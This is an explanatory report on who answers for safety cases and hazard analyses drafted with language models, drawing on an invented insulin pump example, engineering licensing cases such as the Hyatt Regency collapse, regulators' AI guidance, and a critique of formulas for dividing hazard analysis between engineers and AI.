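# Accountability for AI-Drafted Safety Arguments in High-Stakes Engineering

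## What safety cases and specifications are, and where AI now drafts them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that build or run reactors, aircraft and medical devices write safety cases to convince themselves and then a regulator. Britain's standard nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, according to *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends, but does not require, that makers of pumps that deliver drugs into patients write one. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers arguments with the same structure about security or other properties.

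A safety case draws on two other documents, a hazard analysis and a specification. The hazard analysis records a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm, along with their causes and controls. The specification states what the system must do and under which assumptions. Language models now help write all three documents, and engineers also use them to look for faults in what people or other models have written.

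### An insulin pump on paper

*Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) compares a safety case to a case in court. A jury needs evidence to have a reason to believe an argument, and it needs the argument to understand what evidence such as a bag of fingerprints proves. A safety case likewise contains a claim that its author asserts, evidence in the form of tests, analyses or records, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

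Take an invented device, a small pump that a person with type 1 diabetes wears on a belt. It pushes insulin through a thin tube under the skin, a trickle all day and a larger dose at meals. Cut down to the bones, its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The pump is acceptably safe for people with type 1 diabetes who use it at home. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The pump delivers the dose the user has entered, to within 5%. |
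| Evidence for sub-claim 1 | Bench tests that weigh the fluid delivered at several speeds, temperatures and battery levels. |
| Sub-claim 2 | If the tube blocks, an alarm sounds in time for the wearer to act. |
| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | Timed tests with clamped tubes; a trial of how users respond to the alarm at home. |
| Defeater for sub-claim 1 | Unless someone has filled the reservoir with double-strength insulin. |

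A real safety case has many more layers, and its writers still have to argue that the sub-claims together establish the top claim and that the bench tests resemble use on a belt.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. In the table's example, the pump measures volume, but U100 insulin has 100 units per millilitre and U200 has 200. Someone who enters 5 units gets 0.05 ml, which is 10 units if the reservoir holds U200. Confusing the two could change the dose twofold and cause dangerously low blood sugar, according to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*. The bench tests are still accurate, but the step from "right volume" to "right dose" fails because it relied on the unwritten assumption that the reservoir held U100. The company could point out that the U200 package insert already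 warns against use in pumps. A sceptical reviewer would reply that people misread labels, and would ask for a reservoir that accepts only U100 cartridges.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York, each claim goes in a box and must be a statement that is true or false. Lines run down to sub-claims and finally to evidence, which is labelled with a noun phrase such as "flow test results". A parallelogram explains how the author split up a claim, a rounded box gives context, an oval marked "A" holds an assumption, and a diamond marks a claim as unfinished. The assumption "The reservoir holds U100 insulin" belongs in an oval beside sub-claim 1. The diagram is only an aid. On one of their NASA slides in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon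 and Lehman (2025) repeat three times that a safety argument is not a big tree.

Most of the sub-claims come from the hazard analysis. In a March 2014 version of its pump guidance, which predates the final one, FDA sorts the hazards into delivery errors (wrong dose, time or site), the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns, shocks or air in the bloodstream. Engineers then look for causes. With a fault tree, they start from the harm and work down to the events that could produce it. With failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start from a part, such as the tube, and work out how it could fail and what would follow. If the tube kinks, for example, insulin stops and blood sugar climbs for hours. The control for this failure is a pressure sensor with an alarm, and sub-claim 2 is that this control works.

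Hazard analysis therefore looks for faults in the pump, while a defeater points to a fault in the pump's safety case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Defeater Cards*, but in practice the two can overlap. Graydon and Lehman observe that some published defeaters are ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power, and ask whether searching for defeaters adds to the older safety analysis or replaces it. The U200 mix-up is arguably both a hazard and a defeater.

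### How a pump can meet its specification and still do harm

Suppose the pump's specification has three requirements: deliver the entered dose to within 5%, sound an alarm within a set time of a blockage, and reject any single dose above 25 units. Verification means checking that the pump meets them. When testers enter 26 units, the pump rejects the dose, and when they enter 24, it delivers 24, so it passes.

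Validation means checking that the specified requirements are the right ones. The engineers who chose the 25-unit limit had an adult in mind, but the company sells the pump to anyone with type 1 diabetes, including small children. If a parent enters 20 units for a six-year-old instead of 2.0, the pump accurately delivers 20 units, as specified, and the child may die. More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because every test assumed the 25-unit limit was correct.

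Weinstock and Goodenough discuss a pump that must raise an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before its battery runs out. Testers can prove that it does by using old and new batteries under different loads, but these tests don't show whether 10 minutes is long enough for someone to come, or whether anyone will hear the alarm. Largely for this reason, the FDA counts the patient, the user and the environment of use as parts of the pump system. It believes that better verification and validation could have prevented many of the injuries reported to it.

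In aviation, the weak point seems to be validation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have attributed all such failures to the requirements. (They use "requirements" for what a system must do and reserve "specification" for how it will work, which differs slightly from the usage here.) Fixes also introduce new hazards. Their example is a fire suppression system for an electronics bay, which can itself fail, so the engineers have to repeat the process.

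### The people involved

- The author writes the document, or has a model write it and edits the result.
- The signatory is the named person who seals, signs or formally approves it.
- The duty holder is the organisation that law makes responsible for safety: a nuclear licensee, or here the pump company.
- The independent assessor checks the work from outside the team that did it.
- The regulator decides whether the system may operate or go on sale.
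- The tool supplier provides the AI system, and may know nothing about insulin.

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), an assessor who is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer does both the verification and the validation.

Responsibility, accountability and liability are easily confused. The test engineer who clamps tubes and times alarms is responsible for that task. The signatory is accountable for the result and must be able to explain why the company believed the alarm was fast enough, even if someone else ran the test. Liability is what the law imposes after harm, such as compensation or a penalty, and it can fall on a company whose staff all did their jobs properly. Everyday usage is looser. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* describes the duty holder as the party "who is responsible for safety", which in these terms is closer to accountability.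 A company can give a drafting task to a language model, but it still needs a person to be accountable for the result. Where a licensed engineer must seal the work, the law also requires responsible charge, meaning the engineer must have direct control and professional knowledge of the work before sealing it.

### The jobs given to AI

Researchers have tried language models on nearly every document in this chain. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers from 2023 to 2026. The largest group, 29 papers, covers FMEA, while 14 cover assurance cases and defeaters. The evidence is limited, since 26 papers discuss ideas without a full implementation and 38 rely mainly on well-worded prompts. In industry, suppliers have offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors, with document search and regulatory paperwork as a main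 use, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

Cost is an obvious motive for drafting with AI. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of respondents named certification costs as a reason for withdrawing medical products from the EU market. But they also worry that models could add more unverified text to a process that already requires many documents. Regulators have been trying to simplify safety cases. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announces simpler guidance, after a government-commissioned taskforce called for a fundamental reset.

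The plainest of the jobs is drafting text. A model with only its training to draw on has never seen the pump's test reports, so developers connect it to the project's files, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, describe such a system in detail, though for a cybersecurity law and not for safety. It works roughly like this:

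1. Software cuts the documents into overlapping pieces of 3,000 characters and converts each piece into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. The model receives one legal requirement and a short description of the product.
3. It writes a search query, gets back the closest passages, and searches again with better terms.
4. Once it has gathered enough, by its own estimate, it writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, with pointers from the evidence to the source documents.

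Across 70 cases for a wildfire monitoring system, 307 of 356 evidence items (86.2%) had a pointer. Ikhwantri and colleagues state that this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. For the pump's section on blocked tubes, a system of this kind would fetch the alarm requirement, the old FMEA rows and the timing tests. It might also fetch last year's requirement, which allowed a slower alarm, and cite it accurately even though it is out of date.

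Models also propose hazards and defeaters. Gangopadhyay and colleagues give an example of a useful proposal after a software change to a hospital pump. It would point out that the new threshold for detecting blockages reacts slowly at low flow, so a delayed alarm may leave a patient short of the drug without a timely response. The studies they reviewed report that models produce candidates quickly but also miss rare hazards, repeat suggestions and offer weak remedies.

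In an early test, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (*CoDefeater*, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider and one for a drone's battery, and asked it for defeaters. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had written and missed fewer than 15% outright. It also produced five plausible new ones for the drone, including attacks by birds. It struggled with defeaters that question an assumption buried in the claim itself, as the U200 insulin defeater does. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models. Graydon and Lehman's objection to such tests still applies. The human-written examples were public before the models' training ended, so a model may be reproducing what it has read.

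A third job is translation from prose into formal notation. Software that checks a design mathematically can't work from ordinary English, and *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) evaluates how well off-the-shelf models can bridge the gap. Linear temporal logic expresses statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. The pump's alarm requirement might come out as

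G (blocked → F alarm)

where G means "always" and F means "eventually": whenever the tube is blocked, an alarm sounds at some later point. The formula is tidy and wrong. The prose set a time limit, and an alarm that sounds next Tuesday satisfies the formula. Earlier researchers met both oversimplified and fabricated specifications, as *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) recounts.

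*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a trial in which Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and then back into English. Meaning changed or was lost in 36 of them (about 13%). For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" came back as "complexities". Translating back exposed most large losses, but it could not expose an error in the logical form if the model undid that error when translating back.

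The last use of AI is to criticise drafts. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores automatic review of safety cases in GSN, and other developers have one model write a draft and another criticise it. In a critique loop, one or more models repeatedly criticise a draft, and a model or person revises it each time. One risk is shared error, a flaw that several reviewers, human or AI, all miss. Gangopadhyay and colleagues treat such checks as aids to expert review that cannot prove correctness.

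### An author nobody can question

Review practices for safety documents developed when people wrote them. An assessor who doubts the 25-unit limit can ask the engineer who set it. If the engineer replies "we took it over from our adult model", the assessor can immediately see the problem for children. A language model will also give a fluent answer, but it generates that answer when asked, and the answer may have no connection with how the number got into the draft. A log of the model's searches helps because it lists the documents the model retrieved, but it isn't evidence that anyone considered six-year-olds.

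Bloomfield is concerned with how writing a safety case helps the writer. He treats the case as a way for an organisation to show that it understands its system, and suggests that people sometimes produce good cases because they struggle with them. A company that wants that understanding will automate differently from one that wants only the finished report. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a machine's draft is a different task from writing one, and that as of May 2025 nobody knew how well people supervise such drafts.

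Reviewers can also lose the reasoning behind documents written entirely by people, because engineers retire or change jobs and, as Gohar and colleagues find in *Defeater Cards*, teams often fail to record why they raised or dismissed a defeater. The paper proposes a card for each defeater, including those that failed, that records who or what raised it, with what expertise, and how the challenge ended. A provenance record applies the same idea to a whole document by recording who or what produced each part, from which sources, and who checked it. Without one, an assessor may not know where to direct questions. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) shows a model-written case that links its parts in a different pattern from the human original, but cautions that telling model-written and human-written cases apart could be difficult,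 especially when the set of safety requirements is very large.

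## Deciding who answers for the document

When a model drafts part of a safety document, someone has to decide in advance which person will answer for it. Licensing law in the United States settled this question decades ago for buildings and bridges. Each state licenses professional engineers, and a licensed engineer who approves a drawing or report stamps it with a personal seal. The engineer then answers for the contents, no matter who drafted them.

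### What a seal asserts

Under the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 137.33*, the seal assures users that the named engineer did the work or directly supervised it, and shows how much of the work the engineer is vouching for. The engineer must therefore have had responsible charge of that work.

Engineering bodies differ on how much control an engineer needs over a document to answer for it. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, requires authority to change or reject the work while it is still in progress, and enough knowledge to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The National Society of Professional Engineers, an American association, is stricter. Under the definition in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence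 in Engineering Practice*, the engineer must take part "from conception to completion", and reviewing a document after others have prepared it doesn't count.

That definition is hard to apply to AI drafting. An engineer who types a prompt, receives 200 pages and reads them carefully appears to have only reviewed a finished document. Missouri courts have twice ruled, the first time after a disaster, on an engineer's responsibility for work that someone else drafted.

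### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The fourth-floor walkway had hung directly above the second-floor one. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) traced the failure to the joints where steel hanger rods met the beams of the fourth-floor walkway.

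In the original design, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through a beam of the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second floor. A nut on the rod held up each beam. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this and proposed two shorter rods instead. The upper rod would end at the fourth-floor beam, and the lower rod would hang from that beam and carry the second-floor walkway.

Call the load that each walkway puts on one rod P. The forces then come out like this:

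| Where | One continuous rod | Two separate rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod at the roof | 2P | 2P |
| Joint at the fourth-floor beam | P | 2P |
| Joint at the second-floor beam | P | P |

With two rods instead of one, the lower walkway hung from the fourth-floor beam rather than directly from the rod, so the joint under that beam had to hold up both walkways. Someone who checked only the total weight on the roof would have found no difference.

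The joint was too weak even as first drawn, with about 60% of the capacity that the city's building code required, and the change reduced that to 31%. The joint as built could barely carry the walkways themselves, but Marshall and colleagues concluded that the original joint, although it violated the code, could have carried the people on them that evening.

Many people had a chance to notice. Havens put the two rods into its shop drawings, the detailed drawings from which a fabricator cuts and welds steel, and the contractor, the architect and the structural engineers, G.C.E. International, all stamped them. The disciplinary case that ended with the Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) revealed what happened inside G.C.E. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had put his seal on the structural drawings,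 and Daniel Duncan ran the project under him.

Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the joint. Havens read his drawings as showing a joint that the engineers had already designed, so neither had properly worked out whether it would hold. When a technician at G.C.E. asked about the change from one rod to two, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept." An architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was, without having done the necessary calculations. Then part of the building's atrium roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium. The firm reported that the "suspended bridges" were satisfactory, although it had checked only the roof steel.

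### Why Gillum could not pass the duty on

Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's, and all three appealed. They argued mainly that structural engineers customarily leave some joints to the fabricator. Gillum added that he could not accept responsibility for the shop drawings because he "had no authority over these employees".

The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected this defence. Under the state's statute, an engineer who seals any of the plans becomes responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attaches a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached none, and custom could not override the statute. The statute also exempted a fabricator's employees from licensing, so accepting the defence would have left engineering decisions with people whom the board could not discipline. The judges found it "inconceivable" that the legislature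 had intended that.

The duty was therefore "non-delegable". Gillum could assign the task of designing a joint to Duncan, and Duncan could assign it to Havens, but neither could hand off responsibility for the result. The court held that the engineers would have been open to discipline even if the walkways had never fallen, because they breached their duty when their design went into the building. It upheld the finding of gross negligence, which it took to mean conscious indifference to a professional duty. It reversed one finding against Gillum, over the atrium check, because the board had never charged him with it.

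By the same logic, an engineer could not hand responsibility to a language model, which no board can discipline either. It is harder to say whether an engineer may seal a model's draft after a thorough review. In the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Bird v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers, Professional Land Surveyors* (2008), an architect had quarrelled with a client over fees and refused to finish the plans for a warehouse. The client took the unfinished plans to an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed and modified them, did new structural calculations and sealed them. The licensing board suspended Bird for not supervising the architect. The court reversed the decision, holding that "prepared" does not mean "drafted" and that Bird had prepared the plans by checking them thoroughly and taking responsibility for everything in them.

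The court limited this ruling to drafts by another licensed professional, and held that an engineer must directly supervise an unlicensed drafter. A model has no licence, but an engineer could argue that it is an instrument, like a calculator, and that the person who directs and reworks its output has prepared the document. This argument seems reasonable for an engineer who guided the analysis throughout, but weak for one who first saw the analysis when it was finished.

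### An ethics board considers an AI draft

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on hypothetical cases, has considered a similar one. Engineer A is a capable environmental engineer but not a confident writer, and the mentor who used to review A's drafts has just retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. A uses unfamiliar AI software for both.

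A carefully checks the report, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, then seals it as a draft. A gives the plans only a cursory look. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people had written it. The client also finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

The board asked three questions.

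1. Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check? Partly. A was competent in the subject and had kept the report under "direction and control". But A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out technical citations.
2. Was it ethical to use AI for the plans, given the high-level review? Using the tool was acceptable. Sealing the plans without having kept responsible charge was not, and the board took the errors as a sign that A had not reviewed them properly.
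3. Did A have to tell the client about the AI? No, unless the contract required it. The board saw no universal rule on the point, although it favoured openness where AI plays a substantial part.

The third answer is hard to reconcile with the board's own discussion, which argues that AI had shaped both documents so much that the duty to give credit warranted disclosure. The first is also hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition of responsible charge, since A reviewed the report after the software had drafted it. Perhaps the difference is that A had been observing the site for over a year and chose what went into the software. NSPE compares proper use of AI to directing an engineering intern, in which the engineer sets the constraints, challenges the work and accepts it only after understanding it.

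A hazard analysis resembles A's plans more than A's report. Checking each statement against a journal will expose false ones, but the worst fault is usually a hazard that nobody wrote down. A's client could spot the missing safety features because the regulations required them, but no regulation lists every way a new device can hurt someone.

### What licensing boards now ask

The regulators and engineering bodies that have published guidance on AI all leave responsibility with the engineer. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as another software tool and concludes that existing law covers it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) has 69 member boards, according to its *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025). In 2025 it adopted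 Position Statement 6.10 on AI, which asks those boards to write specific guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shares the statement with Idaho's engineers but warns that the state has not adopted it into law or rule.

In Canada, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) applies in Newfoundland and Labrador, where engineers cannot defend themselves in disciplinary proceedings by blaming software. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues and published by the European federation Engineers Europe, describes sign-off as personal and impossible to delegate to tools.

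| Source | What an engineer using AI should do | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Check that outputs are complete and accurate; take on no project outside existing competence | The opinion is advisory; the rules it cites bind |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Control all data inputs; be able to reproduce the output without any AI program | These are guidelines; the rule on responsible charge binds |
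| NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | Check outputs independently; document methods, sources and assumptions | Only where a state adopts it |
| PEGNL | Test the tool on problems with known answers; disclose AI use that materially affects the work | It is a guideline, but ignoring it could lead to discipline |
| Cortis and colleagues | For safety-critical uses, verify and validate formally, trace outputs to sources and get an independent review | No |

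Most of these also ask engineers to keep records, but they differ more on disclosure. An engineer in Newfoundland must tell clients when AI materially influences a deliverable, whereas NSPE's Engineer A had no such duty. PEGNL also accepts that nobody can inspect the internal logic of most language models, so it asks for closer professional oversight.

North Carolina's requirement that engineers be able to reproduce the output is the toughest in the table, but it is unclear what it means for a hazard analysis. An engineer can check a beam calculation by hand. Two good teams analysing the same pump would list different hazards, so exactly reproducing a model's list can't be the aim. A more sensible reading is that the engineer must be able to reach the important conclusions alone and defend them. Actually doing this would take up much of the time the model saved, but if the engineer doesn't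 do it, it may be hard to tell whether they could.

### Work that nobody has to seal

None of this applies to the insulin pump from the previous section, at least not in Missouri. The licensing statute in *Duncan* exempts full-time employees of manufacturers when their engineering relates to the manufacture, sale or installation of the company's own products. Many other states have similar "industrial exemptions". Much of the engineering behind American aircraft, cars and software therefore has no engineer's seal, and no engineer would lose a licence over it.

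The duty then falls on the organisation. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) cites Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, under which organisations have duties to their employees and to others whom their activities may affect. Breaching these duties can bring criminal sanctions, and under official guidance, organisations should assess risks before anyone gets hurt. A company would struggle to follow that guidance with an assessment that nobody on its staff understood.

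What an organisation has to answer for varies by industry. A British nuclear licensee runs the plant that its safety case describes, and must keep the case adequate as pumps age and procedures change. It remains responsible for this even if it buys the analysis from a contractor or generates it with a model. An aircraft manufacturer applying for a type certificate, which approves a design, must show that the design meets the applicable requirements and certify that it has complied, under section 21.20 of the US federal aviation regulations. Most of the aircraft then belong to others, and each owner or operator is primarily responsible for keeping its own aircraft airworthy.

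Which organisation answers for a document affects what happens to a bad assumption in it. Suppose a model writes into a hazard analysis that mechanics will inspect a valve every 500 hours. At a nuclear plant, the licensee employs or hires the mechanics and can check whether they do. An aircraft manufacturer has to put the assumption in the maintenance instructions and rely on an airline to follow them. If nobody at the manufacturer notices the assumption, the airline will never hear of it. In both industries the law makes an organisation responsible, but that organisation still has to choose a person who can explain the document.

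### Four senses of "responsible"

Companies often record such choices in a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, find these charts too coarse for complicated projects and distinguish four senses of "responsibility". They write about AI used in cars and clinics, but the distinctions also apply to AI that drafts documents.

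Role responsibility comes with a job, such as the duty to check shop drawings. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, and legal responsibility means liability. Moral responsibility, as they use it, means answerability, which is when others may fairly ask a person to justify what they did. In the 2023 version it meant deserving praise or blame. They changed it partly because safety engineers want colleagues to report mistakes without fear, and a person can owe an explanation without having done wrong.

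An AI system has no agency, so its responsibility can only be causal. If a model leaves out a hazard, the omission may help cause an injury, but asking the model to justify itself is futile.

The Hyatt case shows that the other senses of responsibility can apply to different parties. Havens helped cause the collapse by proposing the second rod, but the court held the engineers responsible for the joint. Gillum had role responsibility as the engineer in charge, and part of his legal responsibility was vicarious, meaning that he answered for Duncan's failures because of their relationship. Within the American Society of Civil Engineers, people disagreed about how much blame fell on the engineer whose seal was on the design. According to ASCE (2007), the society's conduct committee wanted to expel him, but the board found him "vicariously responsible" rather than grossly negligent and suspended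 him for three years.

### Does the signatory just absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink".

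In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and each time it lost the information about her path. The safety driver was distracted and reacted too late. Uber had underestimated how much drivers would come to trust the system and had not monitored the driver's attention. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver was held criminally liable for endangerment.

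A signatory could end up in the same position. If a hazard analysis with 2,000 rows reached the chief engineer on Thursday for signature on Friday, with no record of where the rows came from, the signature would add almost nothing to safety and would mainly give investigators someone to hold responsible.

The usual reply is that such an engineer must refuse to sign, and the rules for licensed work support it. *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 137.37* makes it misconduct to knowingly seal a document whose use may endanger the public. "Knowingly" leaves a loophole, since an engineer who hasn't managed to check the analysis doesn't know that it is dangerous. North Carolina closes it by forbidding engineers to seal any work they were not in responsible charge of. An engineer there who couldn't check the 2,000 rows would break the rule by sealing them, even if every row turned out to be right.

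Gillum complained that he had no authority over the fabricator's staff. This is a crumple-zone argument, and a poor one in his case, because his firm had the shop drawings, could reject them, and had procedures that called for a detailed check of joints like this one. The chief engineer with one day to read 2,000 rows has a far better complaint. Outside licensed work, that engineer may also have no rule to cite when refusing to sign, and a manager can find someone else who will. So the reply succeeds only if the organisation makes refusal possible by giving the signatory enough time, access to the sources and protection from punishment for delay.

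Even then, a right to refuse to sign doesn't help when engineers wrongly believe they have understood the document. Duncan seems to have believed that two rods were much the same as one, so he needed someone to make him do the calculation. A well-written AI draft could leave an engineer with the same false confidence.

### Assigning the duties for one hazard analysis

Suppose a model drafts the failure mode and effects analysis for blocked tubes in the insulin pump. The draft omits blockages at very low flow, when pressure builds slowly and the alarm sounds late, and one of these blockages harms a child. The table assigns each duty to one holder and lists the question that holder would face afterwards. For work that needs an engineer's seal, the chief engineer's duty would go to a licensed engineer who had directed the analysis from the start.

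| Duty | Who holds it | Kind of responsibility | Question after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate draft rows | Language model | Causal only | None; the hazard analyst answers for the draft |
| Choose the source files, direct the model, accept or reject each row | Hazard analyst | Role and moral | Why did you accept a table that had no row for low flow? |
| Decide how late an alarm may safely be | Clinical lead | Role and moral | Did your limit allow for a small child? |
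| Challenge the analysis from outside the team | Independent assessor | Role and moral | Which flow rates did you ask about? |
| Sign or refuse | Chief engineer, appointed before drafting starts | Role and moral; legal where the law provides | Why did you believe the list was complete enough? |
| Give the chief engineer time, records and protection for refusing | Pump company's directors | Role, moral and legal | How long did the review get, and what would a refusal have cost? |
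| Update the analysis once the pump is on sale | Pump company, through a named safety manager | Role, moral and legal | What did you do about the first report of a late alarm? |
| Tell customers about the AI tool's known faults | Tool supplier | Role and moral; legal depending on contract and law | Did you know that the tool tended to miss rare operating conditions? |

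## Dividing the analysis between engineers and AI

In the pump example, a language model drafts the table of blocked-tube failures and the hazard analyst accepts or rejects each row. The missing row for low flow is hard to notice because the analyst checks only the rows in the table. An analyst who had listed the failures before turning to the model might have thought of low flow.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that whether AI improves a hazard analysis depends entirely on how engineers use it, not on how capable it is. The paper describes four ways to divide the work and gives a formula for the quality of each, but the formulas contradict that claim.

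### Four arrangements

- AI first: the AI drafts the whole analysis and engineers review it. Siddique calls this "serial dependency" and considers it the default in both research and practice.
- Separate work: engineers and AI each analyse the pump without seeing the other's results, and a lead analyst merges the lists.
- Clerical AI: engineers do all the safety reasoning, while the AI formats tables, fills in templates and looks up cross-references to standards.
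- Human first: an engineer finishes an analysis alone, then gives it to the AI and asks what is missing.

The "competence shadow" of the title is the set of hazards that people never consider because they are working from an AI's draft. Siddique expects four mechanisms to produce it under AI-first review.

In scope framing, the draft sets the categories. If it sorts failures by part (tube, connector, pressure sensor), a reviewer can easily think of another part but is less likely to think of a parent who sleeps through the alarm. Reviewers also give most of their attention to what is already on the page, because checking 200 rows is a finite job with visible progress, while searching for a missing row has no clear end. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70% of the effort.

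When a reviewer does think of a new hazard, they drop it, assuming that a system trained on so many analyses would have listed it if it were real. Finally, managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the analysis, which makes the other three mechanisms worse.

### The formulas

Siddique scores an analysis by the share of all safety-critical issues it identifies. In the paper's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of them (h = 0.85) and the AI alone finds 65% (a = 0.65).

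Under AI-first review, the final list contains everything the AI found plus whatever the reviewer adds. Each mechanism reduces the reviewer's ability to a fraction of normal: 0.8 after scope framing, 0.3 because only 30% of the effort goes into searching, 0.7 because the reviewer drops 30% of the findings that the AI lacks, and 0.6 because management has cut the time by 40%. The product of these fractions, r, is about 0.10. A reviewer who would normally find 85% of the issues therefore finds only 8.6% of those that the AI missed. The final list contains 68% of all the issues, which is fewer than the engineer would have found without the AI.

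| Arrangement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, one reviewer | a + (1 − a) × r × h | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1008 × 0.85 = 68% |
| Separate work, k engineers | 1 − c × m − (1 − c) × (1 − h)^k × (1 − a) | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 88% |
| Clerical AI | h × (1 − e × d) | 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) = 84% |
| Human first | h + (1 − h) × y × (1 − z) × a | 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 90% |

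For separate work, c is how strongly the errors of the engineers and the AI are correlated, m is the chance that everyone misses an issue when they are, and there are three engineers. For clerical AI, e is the chance that someone gives the AI a job that needed safety judgement, and d is the share of issues this affects. In the human-first formula, y is the share of the AI's suggestions that the engineer accepts, and z is how far the engineer's list narrows the AI's search.

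Siddique says that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, but maintains that the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values. However, the ranking of the four arrangements does not hold across that range.

### Checking the ranking

The paper gives a condition for AI-first review to do at least as well as one engineer alone:

a ≥ h × (1 − r) / (1 − r × h)

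With the example's own values, the numerator is 0.85 × 0.8992 = 0.7643 and the denominator is 1 − 0.0857 = 0.9143, so the AI must find at least 0.836 of the issues, not the 0.74 that Siddique prints. If the AI found 74%, AI-first review would find only 76%, compared with the engineer's 85%. The correct figure strengthens the warning, because the AI must be almost as good as the engineer for AI-first review to match the engineer's result.

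The comparison between the other arrangements is less fair because separate work has three engineers, while AI-first and human-first have one each. With a single engineer, separate work drops from 88% to 84%, slightly below an engineer working alone. With three engineers, removing the AI from the formula lowers the result by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

On the other hand, only the formula for separate work includes a 12-point penalty for shared error, although an engineer and an AI that consult each other in the human-first arrangement can surely have the same blind spots. If both arrangements have one engineer, no shared error, and the same 70% chance that a person accepts what the AI found, separate work scores 92% and human-first scores 90%. The two-point difference comes entirely from the AI's tendency to follow the engineer's list, which it can't do if it never sees the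 list.

AI-first review still comes last with a 65% AI. Even three reviewers would raise it only to 73%. But if the AI finds 90% of the issues, the order changes:

| Arrangement | AI finds 65% | AI finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 68% | 91% |
| Separate work, three engineers | 88% | 88% |
| Clerical AI | 84% | 84% |
| Human first | 90% | 92% |

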